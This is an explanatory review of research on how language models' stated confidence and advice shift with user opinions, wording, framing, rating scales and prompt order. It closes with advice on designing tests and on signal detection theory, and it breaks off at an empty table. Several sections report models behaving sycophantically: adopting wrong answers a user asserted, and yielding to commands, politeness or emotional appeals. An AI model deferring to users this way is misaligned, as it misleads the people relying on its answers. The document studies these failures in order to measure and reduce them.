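BASIL's normative measure compares the probability a model gives with the one its own estimates imply. The model estimates how likely the outcome is before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be with and without the outcome. Bayes' rule turns these three numbers into the probability the model should give after the evidence. The measure is how much further the model's stated probability is from that one, on average, once the user has given an opinion.

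Overall, the user's opinion changed this error only slightly, raising it for some models and lowering it for others. The error rose when the user's support raised a probability that was already too high, and fell when it raised one that had been too low. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason. But we learn little from the increase, because raising a probability that is already too high always increases the error.

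A deeper problem is that the target is the right probability given the evidence alone, although Atwell and colleagues say that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. A model that correctly went from 80% to 73% after hearing from the walker would score as 7 points worse. The measure is fair only if the user's opinion provides no information. Otherwise, the target should also account for how likely the user would be to hold that opinion if it were true and if it were false.

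### Is sycophancy a form of updating?

Many researchers explain sycophancy as approval-seeking, since people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this explanation overemphasizes the user. They see sycophancy as one failure of a useful general ability to revise answers in response to new information.

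The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They gave each model multiple-choice questions it had already answered correctly, adding a claim that supported a plausible wrong answer and varying only who made the claim. Models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend of the user. They adopted it far more often when it came from an expert, a textbook or several independent sources than when it came from the user. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's.

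In another experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested the approval explanation directly by telling models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. If models agreed with users to please them, they should have agreed less in private, but the user's opinion had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers also checked that the models understood the instruction and could use it in a separate points game, so a missed instruction doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence that models don't adjust their agreement to the audience, but training for approval could still have created a habit that persists when the user won't see the answer.

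Some of these changes of answer may have been rational even though the new answers were wrong. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model is 80% sure of one and divides the other 20% evenly. If a source that is right 90% of the time picks a different option, and its errors are spread evenly, the probability of that option rises from 2% to 65%, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the probability rises to 17%, and the model should keep its answer. Shapira and colleagues agree that we should judge a change by the support available at the time, not by whether it turned out well. But they counted how often these four models changed their answers without first measuring their confidence, so we can't tell from the results how many changes were excessive, or whether newer models still give disagreement more than twice its proper weight, as Gemma did.

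The results show a danger in judging models by sycophancy alone, because a model that rarely defers to users may also rarely follow credible sources. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But it also adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may have been surer of its answers, but that can't explain why the same models followed credible sources less often when the researchers instructed them not to defer to users.

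Shapira and colleagues found a link between sycophancy and deference to reliable sources inside two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, the numbers that training adjusts, that contributed strongly to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. But they also became less willing to follow experts, reference works and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. By comparison, repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so giving in to users and following reliable sources seem to depend on only some of the same weights.

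Shapira and colleagues leave open how much a model should defer to a user. They say the right weight to give a user's confidence or claimed expertise depends on the role we want the model to play and on the stakes (under the heading "The normative boundary remains open").

The question seems less open for confidence, because Bayes' rule determines how confident the model should be once we know how reliable the walker is and what evidence he shares with the model. The stakes can affect how sure the model should be before it recommends eating the mushroom, but not how strongly the walker's opinion counts against "edible". The model's role can affect whether it should go along with a view. For example, if the walker is writing a story in which the mushroom is poisonous, the model can write the next scene without changing its confidence that the real mushroom is edible. The hard part is estimating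 how reliable someone is when the model knows almost nothing about them.

### Which ways of putting an opinion add evidence?

The way a user expresses an opinion can help with that estimate. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared 19 ways of stating a false belief. They combined each with 3,462 facts and asked models two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one. They counted a model as persuaded if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one, and left out facts it hadn't known beforehand. Across 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, ten of the forms were more or less persuasive than chance would explain. The examples here adapt those forms to the mushroom.

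| Form | Example | Persuasiveness | Could the form carry evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited authority | "According to the field guide, it's poisonous" | Higher | Yes, if the guide is reliable |
| Hedge | "It might be poisonous" | Lower | Yes, the speaker is less sure |
| Someone else's belief | "My brother believes it's poisonous" | Lower | Yes, it depends on what the brother knows |
| Question | "Isn't it poisonous?" | Lower | Yes, the speaker may be less sure |
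| Command | "Remember that it's poisonous" | Higher | No |
| Formal tone | "The specimen is of a poisonous species" | Higher | No |
| Talking as if to a child | "Okay sweetie, so it's poisonous" | Higher | No |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept that it's poisonous!" | Higher | No |
| Supposition | "Suppose it's poisonous" | Higher | No, it asserts nothing |
| Counterfactual | "If chanterelles weren't edible, this would be poisonous" | Lower | No, it doesn't assert that it's poisonous |

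The models responded in the right direction to the four forms that could carry evidence. Their response to commands, formal language, baby talk and emotional appeals is harder to defend, because people can use all of these without knowing anything about mushrooms. A model that answers "yes" after "Suppose it's poisonous" may just be accepting the supposition for the sake of the question. Du and colleagues measured acceptance instead of confidence, so a model could become much less sure of the truth without affecting the result.

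Words that express certainty can be evidence too, if people who say they are sure are right more often. In a small side experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, Atwell and colleagues found that the extra effect of the user was 0.59 with "I think" and 0.86 with "I'm pretty sure". A larger effect for "I'm pretty sure" makes sense when the walker first gives his opinion, but less sense if he starts with "I think" and then, having learned nothing more, insists that he is pretty sure because the model disagreed.

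Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, studied persuasion over several turns. GPT-4o wrote up to four messages arguing for a wrong answer, and the researchers checked the model's answer separately after each one. They then changed the messages by presenting the speaker as a supervisor or as "one of us", by making the wording more polite, or by adding statistics. These are the percentages of medical questions on which four messages failed to turn a right answer into a wrong one:

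| Version of the messages | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 13% | 5% |
| From a supervisor | 42% | 2% | 21% |
| From "one of us" | 46% | 6% | 24% |
| More polite | 32% | 8% | 24% |
| With statistics | 28% | 5% | 22% |

Statistics would be good evidence if genuine, and a model that can't check them has some reason to take them seriously. A supervisor's opinion is evidence only if the supervisor knows more about medicine, which rank alone doesn't show. Politeness and group membership aren't evidence. The models didn't follow these distinctions. Politeness weakened GPT-4o mini's resistance almost as much as statistics did, and Mistral 7B became more resistant with every change, whether or not the change could provide evidence.

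Huang and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. In conversations where the model eventually changed its answer, its confidence started at an average of 4.2 and fell with each message before the change. This decline could be partly reasonable when each message contained a new argument, but not when it repeated an old one. The main results average over repetition, logical arguments, appeals to credibility and emotional appeals, so they don't show how much repetition contributed. Asking for the ratings also seemed to lower average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and Huang and colleagues could only guess why.

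A user can also comment on the model instead of the question. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models eight sets of questions with remarks placed in front. Some remarks were critical ("Your last answer was full of mistakes"), some were approving, and some were irrelevant, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

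| Remark | Average stated confidence (out of 10) | Correlation with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

A report of past mistakes can be evidence about how reliable the model is, much like the nurse's report that a doctor hasn't slept. If the model had treated the report as true, criticism should have lowered its confidence, and approval could have raised it a little. Instead, criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks all raised it. Irrelevant remarks raised confidence by 0.23 points without giving the model any information. Approval raised it by 0.15 points more than that, and criticism by only 0.04 points less. Most of the increase after criticism therefore seems to come from the extra text in the prompt, not from what the user said.

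## How much do wording and question format move models' confidence?

Suppose the walker has read that mushrooms like his are edible 80% of the time. He can tell a model that his mushroom has an 80% chance of being edible, or that it has a 20% chance of being inedible, and then ask whether to eat it. Both wordings give the same facts, so the model should give the same advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of wordings like these, using a benchmark called FrameBench-HPS.

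### Gain and loss wordings of one decision

GPT-5 drafted the scenarios, and the researchers selected and edited 240 of them, 60 each about health, finance, education or careers, and legal matters. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. A neutral wording mentions the estimated probability of a positive outcome. Each scenario has three wordings and four probabilities of success (20, 40, 60 and 80%), which makes 2,880 prompts in total.

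The models received each prompt separately. They answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rated the risk of the action and their confidence in the recommendation from 1 to 5. The advice changed category between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of cases, but switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%. In 92% of the changes, the loss wording moved the advice one step towards caution, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

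Random variation explains little of this. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave each prompt to three of the models three times. Two answers to the same wording disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% when one answer was to the gain wording and the other to the loss wording.

The models' confidence ratings differed between the two wordings by 0.70 points on average, and the direction of the difference depended on the odds of success. These ratings are about the recommendation, not the outcome, whose probability the prompt gave. If a model switches from "uncertain" to "no", its two ratings are about different advice, so the average mixes changes in advice with changes in confidence in the same advice.

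| Chance of a good outcome | Average difference, ignoring direction | Loss wording minus gain wording |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | +0.79 |
| 40% | 0.71 | +0.56 |
| 60% | 0.58 | +0.19 |
| 80% | 0.63 | −0.14 |

The loss wording seems to have made acting look less attractive to the models. That would explain why they became more confident in answering "no" when success was unlikely and slightly less confident in answering "yes" when it was likely.

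People who read the answers noticed hardly any difference in confidence. Three raters who couldn't see the models' ratings scored 140 pairs of answers for how certain they sounded. The loss versions scored 3.44 and the gain versions 3.36, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This gap is best compared with the models' average shift of 0.35 points towards higher confidence under the loss wording. The figure of 0.70 ignores direction, so it would be above zero even if the ratings varied at random. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, so they could have missed a small difference. They did, however, find the loss versions more directive and more likely to present the action as risky.

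### Did the two wordings carry the same information?

The wordings are logically equivalent if we take the percentages as exact. A template produced both versions of every scenario, so they were also information equivalent, but nobody had told the models about the template. Most of the scenarios leave out the user's preferences, and a real user who writes "there's a 40% chance it won't work" may be worried about losing money and may need more cautious advice. The models could also have read each percentage as "at least" that much, as people may do with the basketball player's shots. The loss version would then be the worse prospect.

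Two changes to the prompt help test these explanations. In one, Zhang and colleagues told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the prompt described the outcome positively or negatively. In the other, they replaced the original sentence with a standard one that gives both figures, such as a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome.

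| Prompt | Advice changed category | Average difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational wording | 34.2% | 0.477 |
| With the instruction added | 22.8% | 0.400 |
| With the standard sentence | 6.7% | 0.145 |

The standard sentence worked much better, as was almost certain, because putting both figures in a fixed order makes the gain and loss prompts identical. The remaining 6.7% is about what we would expect from asking the same question twice. The standard sentence is a good remedy for an app, which can rewrite a user's probabilities before sending them to the model. Its success doesn't show that the model has learned to treat the two wordings alike, or which of its two original answers was better.

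The instruction is the more revealing test of the models because it removes the "at least" reading and tells them not to draw conclusions from the phrasing. Even with it, changing the framing changed their advice three times as often as repeating the same prompt did. Most of the framing effect was therefore unwarranted, at least in the three models tested this way (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6).

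### Confidence that is stable because it never moves

In FrameBench-HPS, the model receives a probability and gives advice. Stating confidence in a plain factual answer is closer to the mushroom case, and that confidence can look steady across wordings. Matta and colleagues tested this as part of their C1 metrics, a set of checks on whether a model's confidence figures could come from one coherent set of probabilities. They worded each of 1,500 facts in two equivalent ways. The stated confidence of their main model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen, differed between the wordings by only 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, while agreement among 16 repeated answers differed by 0.163.

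The stated confidence looks better only because it was almost always near 100% and could hardly change. On a set of short factual questions, the model's stated confidence in its different answers to the same question added up to about 600%, although only one of those answers could be right.

Another reason to be cautious about the 0.163 is that chance alone could produce much of it. If a model gave its usual answer 70% of the time under both wordings, two samples of 16 answers would still differ by about 0.13 on average. But Matta and colleagues found a sign of a real effect in six other models. When they increased the sample from 4 answers to 16, the difference between wordings grew from 0.44 to 0.51, whereas a difference due only to chance would have shrunk.

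Because steadiness alone proves so little, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, also test whether confidence changes when it should. Their evaluation has three parts:

- Robustness is high if confidence stays the same when the instruction changes but the answer doesn't.
- Stability is high if answers that mean the same thing get the same confidence.
- Sensitivity is high if answers that mean different things get different confidence.

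Robustness and stability are each 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence figures. To calculate sensitivity, Xia and colleagues sample ten answers to a question, group them by meaning, and compare the model's confidence in the largest group with its confidence in the smallest. Suppose a model calls a mushroom a chanterelle eight times and a false chanterelle twice. If it states 90% confidence every time, its stability is 1 and its sensitivity is 0. If it always states 90% for "chanterelle" and 60% for "false chanterelle", its stability is still 1, but its sensitivity is 0.3.

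They tested ten ways of measuring confidence on four sets of factual questions. The 11 models came from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen, OLMo and GPT families, and those of known size had 7 to 123 billion parameters. Averaged over the question sets, four of the measures scored as follows:

| Measure of confidence | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
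| Probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The probe in the last row can't respond to the answer because it isn't given the answer. Stated confidence was little better at responding to it. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, confidence that depended only on the question's difficulty had a sensitivity of zero, although it was almost perfectly calibrated and ranked a right answer above a wrong one 83% of the time.

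High averages can also hide large shifts. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave the same answer to a trivia question about titanium under ten versions of the instruction, all of which asked for a short answer. It stated 100% confidence under five of them and 0% under the other five. The instructions contained no information about chemistry, so no difference in information justifies the change. The robustness score also leaves out the worst cases, because it drops any version of the prompt that changes the answer, which was 12 to 36% of versions depending on the question set.

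Sensitivity also has a weakness, because it rewards differences in either direction. When asked which type of lens is thicker at its edges, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model stated 0% confidence in "concave", which is right, and 100% in "convex", which is wrong, yet it got a perfect score for both stability and sensitivity. In the simulation, random confidence had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as token probabilities in the table, although its stability was only 0.72. Equal confidence can also be correct, since two wrong answers may both deserve 10%. Unlike a reworded instruction, a different answer is a different claim, so the size and direction of the change in confidence should depend on how likely each answer is to be right.

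### What changes when the scale changes?

The walker in the opening example could ask for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a percentage. If the ratings are evenly spaced, with 1 for 0% and 5 for 100%, a confidence of 80% falls at 4.2, which the model has to round to 4, or 75%. Rounding to the nearest rating can move confidence by up to half a step, which is 12.5 percentage points on this scale, 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, so rounding alone can't explain a larger shift.

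A finer scale helps only if the model uses the extra values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models to rate their confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100. For each model, three numbers made up 78 to 92% of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common reply was 95, and it was right on 85% of those questions.

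Dai and Wang then compared scales by how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A score of 1 means the ratings capture all the information available from the model's performance, and 0 means they capture none. All the models did best on the scale from 0 to 20. GPT-5.2 scored 0.95 on it, compared with 0.92 on the scale from 0 to 100 and 0.84 on the one from 0 to 5. The small advantage over the 0-to-100 scale makes sense, because 94% of GPT-5.2's replies on that scale were already multiples of 5, so it lost almost no detail by moving to 21 options.

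Unusual ranges caused more trouble. When the prompt defined 60 as no confidence and 100 as absolute certainty, a model that was 80% confident should have answered 92, since an answer of 80 would have meant 50%. The models' answers stayed near the top of this range, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's answers fell outside the range. These scales carry no information about the question, and converting a percentage to any of them takes one line of arithmetic. The models seem to have used familiar numbers instead of the ones the scale required.

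The wording of the request for confidence also affects the answer. Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of asking, including different number ranges, the words "probability", "certainty" and "confidence", and a list of phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The average standard deviation of stated confidence was 0.087 across these requests, compared with 0.014 when they reworded only the instruction to answer. Switching from numbers to phrases had the largest effect. Some of that effect comes from converting the phrases back to numbers. The researchers counted "almost certain" as 95%, so a model that would otherwise say 100% was recorded at least five points lower.

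Smaller changes in the request had less effect. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions: to rate it from 0 to 1, or to include a confidence score in that range with the answer. Scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The questions that scored highest and lowest were therefore mostly the same under both wordings, but correlation doesn't measure whether scores rose or fell overall, since it would be 1 even if the second wording had lowered every score by 0.2.

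### Does order matter?

The order of documents in a prompt can change a model's confidence even when every word stays the same. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) describes asking Qwen3-8B whether exercise lowers cholesterol, using one document that said it does and another that said it doesn't directly. The model answered "yes" when the supporting document came first and "no" when the other did, and it was nearly certain both times.

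The order of documents can carry some information, because search engines try to put the best results first, but not nearly enough to justify a move from 99% to 1%. That move changes the odds from 99 to 1 in favour to 99 to 1 against, so the order would have to be about 9,800 times as likely if one answer were correct as if the other were.

The order in which researchers ask for probabilities can also change a model's estimates. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude gave substantially different estimates depending on whether they judged the likelihood of the evidence before or after giving their prior and final probabilities. Rewording a scenario about a doctor had no detectable effect on the final probabilities. As with unpacking a description, judging the evidence first may lead to better estimates, but the models had the same facts in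 both cases.

The order of answer options usually has a small effect, but *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an exception. GPT-5-mini favoured the first option by 16 points when it restated its view in its own words, and the last option by 23 points when it answered yes or no. Because the preference reversed with the question format, it clearly wasn't based on the content of the options. These figures measure the model's verdicts, not its confidence.

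A model's confidence in its answer to the same question can justifiably change depending on whether it is asked for that confidence before or after answering, because it has more information afterwards. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was better calibrated in nearly every setting. The gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics, where writing out a solution can expose a mistake.

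A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the researchers put the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed every option in both positions, so the position gave no clue to which option was right. Kim and Kang summarise the result as the model being more confident in its own answers.

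### When the prompt decides which measure looks better

If the way researchers measure confidence affects the result, it can also affect which measure they decide to trust. The token probability of a fixed answer depends heavily on the text before it, so Kim and Kang tested whether changing that text also changed how token probabilities compared with stated confidence. They used five open models and four sets of questions.

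Kim and Kang found that stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 70% of the time. Token probabilities did so 57% of the time after a bare question, but 76% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A researcher would therefore recommend stated confidence after testing with the bare question, but token probabilities after testing with the original prompt. The better measure clearly changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. It also changed in 8 of 20 when Kim and Kang compared calibration instead of ranking.

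Most of the effect came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove the average advantage of stated confidence in ranking answers. The model's credence may not have changed. Both prompts ask the same question, but the bare one invites replies of many forms, including full sentences, so a one-word answer can be an unlikely piece of text even when the model is sure of it. When a model is deciding whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading token probabilities after the prompt that produced that answer.

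When Kim and Kang gave models two accepted forms of the same correct answer to trivia questions, the models' stated confidence was 11 points higher for the standard form than for the alternative. Part of this gap may arise because the models didn't always recognise the less familiar name, such as "penny bun" for "porcini". Their own correct answers matched the standard form 77% of the time and the alternative 18% of the time. Replacing a correct answer with a plausible wrong one lowered stated confidence by only about 6 points across all four question sets. This is a more serious problem, because confidence that barely differs between right and wrong answers is of little use for checking them.

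### Do newer or larger models do better?

FrameBench-HPS gives the broadest comparison of commercial models.

| Model | Advice changed category | Average difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 1.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22% | 0.71 |

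The newer OpenAI and Google models were mostly steadier than the oldest ones from the same company, but GPT-5 was no steadier than GPT-4.1-mini. The ranking isn't reliable. In the smaller test with conversational prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in 14% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32%, the reverse of their order in the table.

Larger models are not consistently less sensitive to wording and format. Xia and colleagues found that their three scores improved mildly as models grew, with many exceptions, and models of up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble when the request for confidence changed. Kim and Kang's effect persisted in models with up to 72 billion parameters. Matta and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers became more sensitive to paraphrase in larger Llama models, with the average spread across equivalent wordings rising from 0.25 at 1 billion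 parameters to 0.63 at 70 billion. The spread in stated confidence was 0.21 for the smallest of these models and 0.64 for the largest, so the near-constant figure from their main Qwen model was far from typical. These tests covered only 35 facts, and a small model that rarely knows the answer may look consistent because its repeated answers disagree under every wording.

The newest models in these comparisons date from early 2026, so later ones may be steadier. But steadiness alone may be a poor way to judge them. In Dai and Wang's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro used fewer distinct numbers than GPT-5.2, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

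## How can a test tell a warranted shift from an unwarranted one?

A useful test has to catch both a model that changes its confidence for no good reason and a model that never changes it. Suppose the developer of a mushroom app has photographs that experts have identified, half of which show edible species. The developer suspects that a new wording of the question lowers the model's confidence and wants to know whether the drop is justified.

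### Building the test

The two prompts should differ in only one way. If the new wording is also longer, or asks for a rating instead of a percentage, the developer can't tell which difference changed the model's stated confidence. Even irrelevant remarks can raise it, so if one prompt adds text, the comparison prompt should add neutral text of the same length.

For each run, the developer should flip a coin to choose the wording, and tell the model so. The wording then carries no information about the mushroom. The developer should explain only how the coin works, because adding "be consistent" would test whether the model can follow that instruction. Running the test without the explanation also helps. If the gap between the wordings is 10 points without it and 3 points with it, about 7 points may have come from the model's guesses about why a speaker would choose those words.

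Replies to a single prompt vary too. If they have a standard deviation of 10 points, two replies will differ by about 11 points on average even when the wording has no effect. The developer should compare averages over many runs, much as FrameBench-HPS compared reworded prompts with repeated ones. With 5 replies to each wording, the difference between the averages has a standard error (roughly, the typical size of a chance difference) of 6.3 points, so a 10-point drop could be chance. With 20 replies to each, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the same drop is unlikely to be chance.

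The developer also has to check whether accuracy changed, and to include some prompt changes that should move confidence. One prompt could mention a sac at the base of the stem and give its frequencies from the earlier Bayes' rule example, which should lower confidence in "edible" from 80% to 33%. A model that always says 80% will pass every check on wording but fail this one.

For *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues wrote questions of this kind and tested 44 open models on them. One set of four asks whether it is wise to use a humidifier or an industrial dehumidifier, each in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. The model needs the same knowledge each time, but the right answer depends on the state of the room. The researchers also scored how much each tool would help, from −3 to +3. No model was reliably more likely to say yes at +3 than at +1. This needn't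 be a mistake, since "yes" is correct for any improvement, but confidence should depend on the strength of evidence as well as its direction. If a sac is twice as common among inedible mushrooms as among edible ones, finding it should lower confidence that a mushroom is edible from 80% to 67%, and a drop to 33% would be too large.

### A drop from 80% to 70%

Suppose the model's average confidence in its answers falls from 80% to 70% under the new wording. Whether the drop is warranted depends on what happened to the model's accuracy.

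| | Original wording | New wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Accuracy, if answers are unaffected | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Accuracy, if answers get worse | 75% | 65% | −10 points |

If a model states 80% confidence under one wording and 70% under the other, but its accuracy is 75% under both, the shift is unwarranted. Comparing the size of the calibration error would not reveal the shift, because the error is five points under both wordings.

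If accuracy falls to 65%, the model's lower stated confidence reflects a real drop in its ability to do the task. The model is five points overconfident both before and after the rewording, so its confidence has changed by the right amount and meets the standard of evidence sensitivity. Rewording a question shouldn't make mushrooms harder to identify, but the fault here is in the model's answers, not its stated confidence. Training the model to keep saying 80% would hide that fault and leave the model 15 points overconfident.

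In practice, a shift may be only partly warranted. If accuracy drops to 71%, this justifies only 4 points of the 10-point drop in confidence. The average changes in confidence and accuracy can also match when the shift is unwarranted. If confidence falls by 20 points only on the easy half of the photographs and accuracy falls by 20 points only on the hard half, both averages drop by 10 points, but the change in confidence is wrong for both halves.

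A test with 100 photographs for one wording and a different 100 for the other can't reliably detect a 10-point drop in accuracy, because the difference has a standard error of about 6.4 points. Using the same 100 photographs for both wordings is more precise. If 12 answers change from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, the standard error is 3.6 points, and the 10-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

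The developer can also test the confidence report separately from the answering, by saving the model's answers to the original wording and asking for its confidence in them under each wording. Because the saved answers don't change, 75% of them are right under every wording, so average confidence in them shouldn't fall. This matters because a model usually rates answers it has just written, and those may also change with the wording. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls randomness, would change how readily three small models gave confident answers without changing how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Temperature changed both, partly because the models gave different answers at different temperatures.

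### Evidence and criterion

Accuracy can fall even if the model is as good as ever at telling edible mushrooms from inedible ones. Signal detection theory, a framework for judgments based on noisy evidence, explains how. It separates discriminability, which is how well the evidence distinguishes the two kinds of case, from the criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before the judge says yes.

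Let H be the share of edible mushrooms that the model calls edible, and F the share of inedible ones that it calls edible. If the evidence for each kind follows a bell curve of the same width, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. Discriminability is d′ and the criterion is c. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to say "edible".

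In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) describes two people taking a memory test for faces. One correctly recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The other correctly recognises 98% of the earlier faces but wrongly "recognises" 50% of the new ones. Their overall scores are 84% and 74%, yet d′, which measures how well a person distinguishes old faces from new ones, is about 2 for both. The second person may have an equally good memory but say "old" more readily.

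The mushroom model's fall from 75% to 65% could have either cause.

| | Edible mushrooms called edible | Inedible mushrooms called edible | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 75% | 25% | 75% | 1.3 | 0 |
| New wording, worse discrimination | 65% | 35% | 65% | 0.8 | 0 |
| New wording, stricter criterion | 34% | 4% | 65% | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The right confidence also differs between the two cases. With worse discrimination, each answer is right 65% of the time. With the stricter criterion, "edible" is right about 90% of the time and "inedible" only 59%, so a model that gave both answers the same confidence would mislead the walker about each. A test would reveal this by checking confidence separately for each answer.

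### How payoffs move the criterion

A stricter criterion can be the right response to higher stakes. Suppose the scoring works as before, with 1 point for recommending an edible mushroom, −L for recommending an inedible one and 0 for advising the walker to leave it. Put the evidence x on a scale where the two bell curves are centred at −d′/2 and d′/2. Evidence x then multiplies the odds that the mushroom is edible by e^(d′x). If half the mushrooms are edible, the model should recommend eating one only when those odds exceed L to 1, which makes the best criterion

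c = ln(L) / d′.

With d′ fixed at 2, the results are:

| Cost of a wrong recommendation (L) | Best criterion | Edible mushrooms recommended | Inedible mushrooms recommended | Right classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 9 | 1.1 | 46% | 2% | 72% |
| 99 | 2.3 | 10% | under 0.1% | 55% |

When L is 9, moving the criterion from 0 to 1.1 reduces accuracy by 12 percentage points but raises the average score from −0.29 to 0.15 points per mushroom. A test that changes the stakes should therefore use the score to evaluate the model's decisions, and use accuracy only to evaluate its confidence.

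People can shift their criterion in this way when instructed to. *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias* reports an average criterion of −0.13 when the instructions emphasised detecting targets and 0.73 when they emphasised avoiding false alarms, while d′ was similar in both conditions.

The measured criterion can also move because a belief has changed for good reason. If the model learns that 80% of the mushrooms in this wood are edible, instead of half, its credence that a mushroom is edible should rise, and it should say "edible" on weaker evidence. Base rates are useful in a test because the right change is known. Going from 50% to 80%, for example, multiplies the odds by four. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave models a base rate and asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Six base models, which had learned only to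 predict text, changed their odds by less than the base rate required. After post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, most changed them by more than required.

### Why behaviour may not show what changed

A shift in the evidence can produce exactly the same answers as a shift in the criterion. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, using the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards. They simulate an observer who sees lines of 5 and 7 cm, with noise of 1.2 cm, and says "long" whenever a line looks longer than 6 cm. Without the illusion, this observer would say "long" to 80% of the long lines and 20% of the short ones.

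Suppose the tails make every line look 0.8 cm longer, so the figures rise to 93% and 43%. They would rise by the same amount if the lines looked no longer but the observer lowered the cut-off to 5.2 cm. Either way, c changes and d′ doesn't, so a change in c doesn't prove that only the observer's willingness to say "long" has changed.

The word "poisonous" could make a model judge every mushroom slightly less likely to be edible, or make it require stronger evidence before saying "edible". Similarly, a model may say 70% where it used to say 80% because it now thinks the claim is less likely to be true, or because it now requires stronger evidence before saying 80%.

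Asking for a second kind of response can help distinguish warranted shifts from unwarranted ones. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* (2023), Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues showed people a line and asked them either to say whether it was longer than a reference line or to reproduce its length. Participants didn't know which task was coming, so the task couldn't affect how they looked at the line. The researchers tried to bias them with a visual illusion, an uneven mix of long and short lines, or penalties for one kind of mistake. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

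| Source of bias | Effect on decisions | Effect on reproduced length |
|---|---|---|
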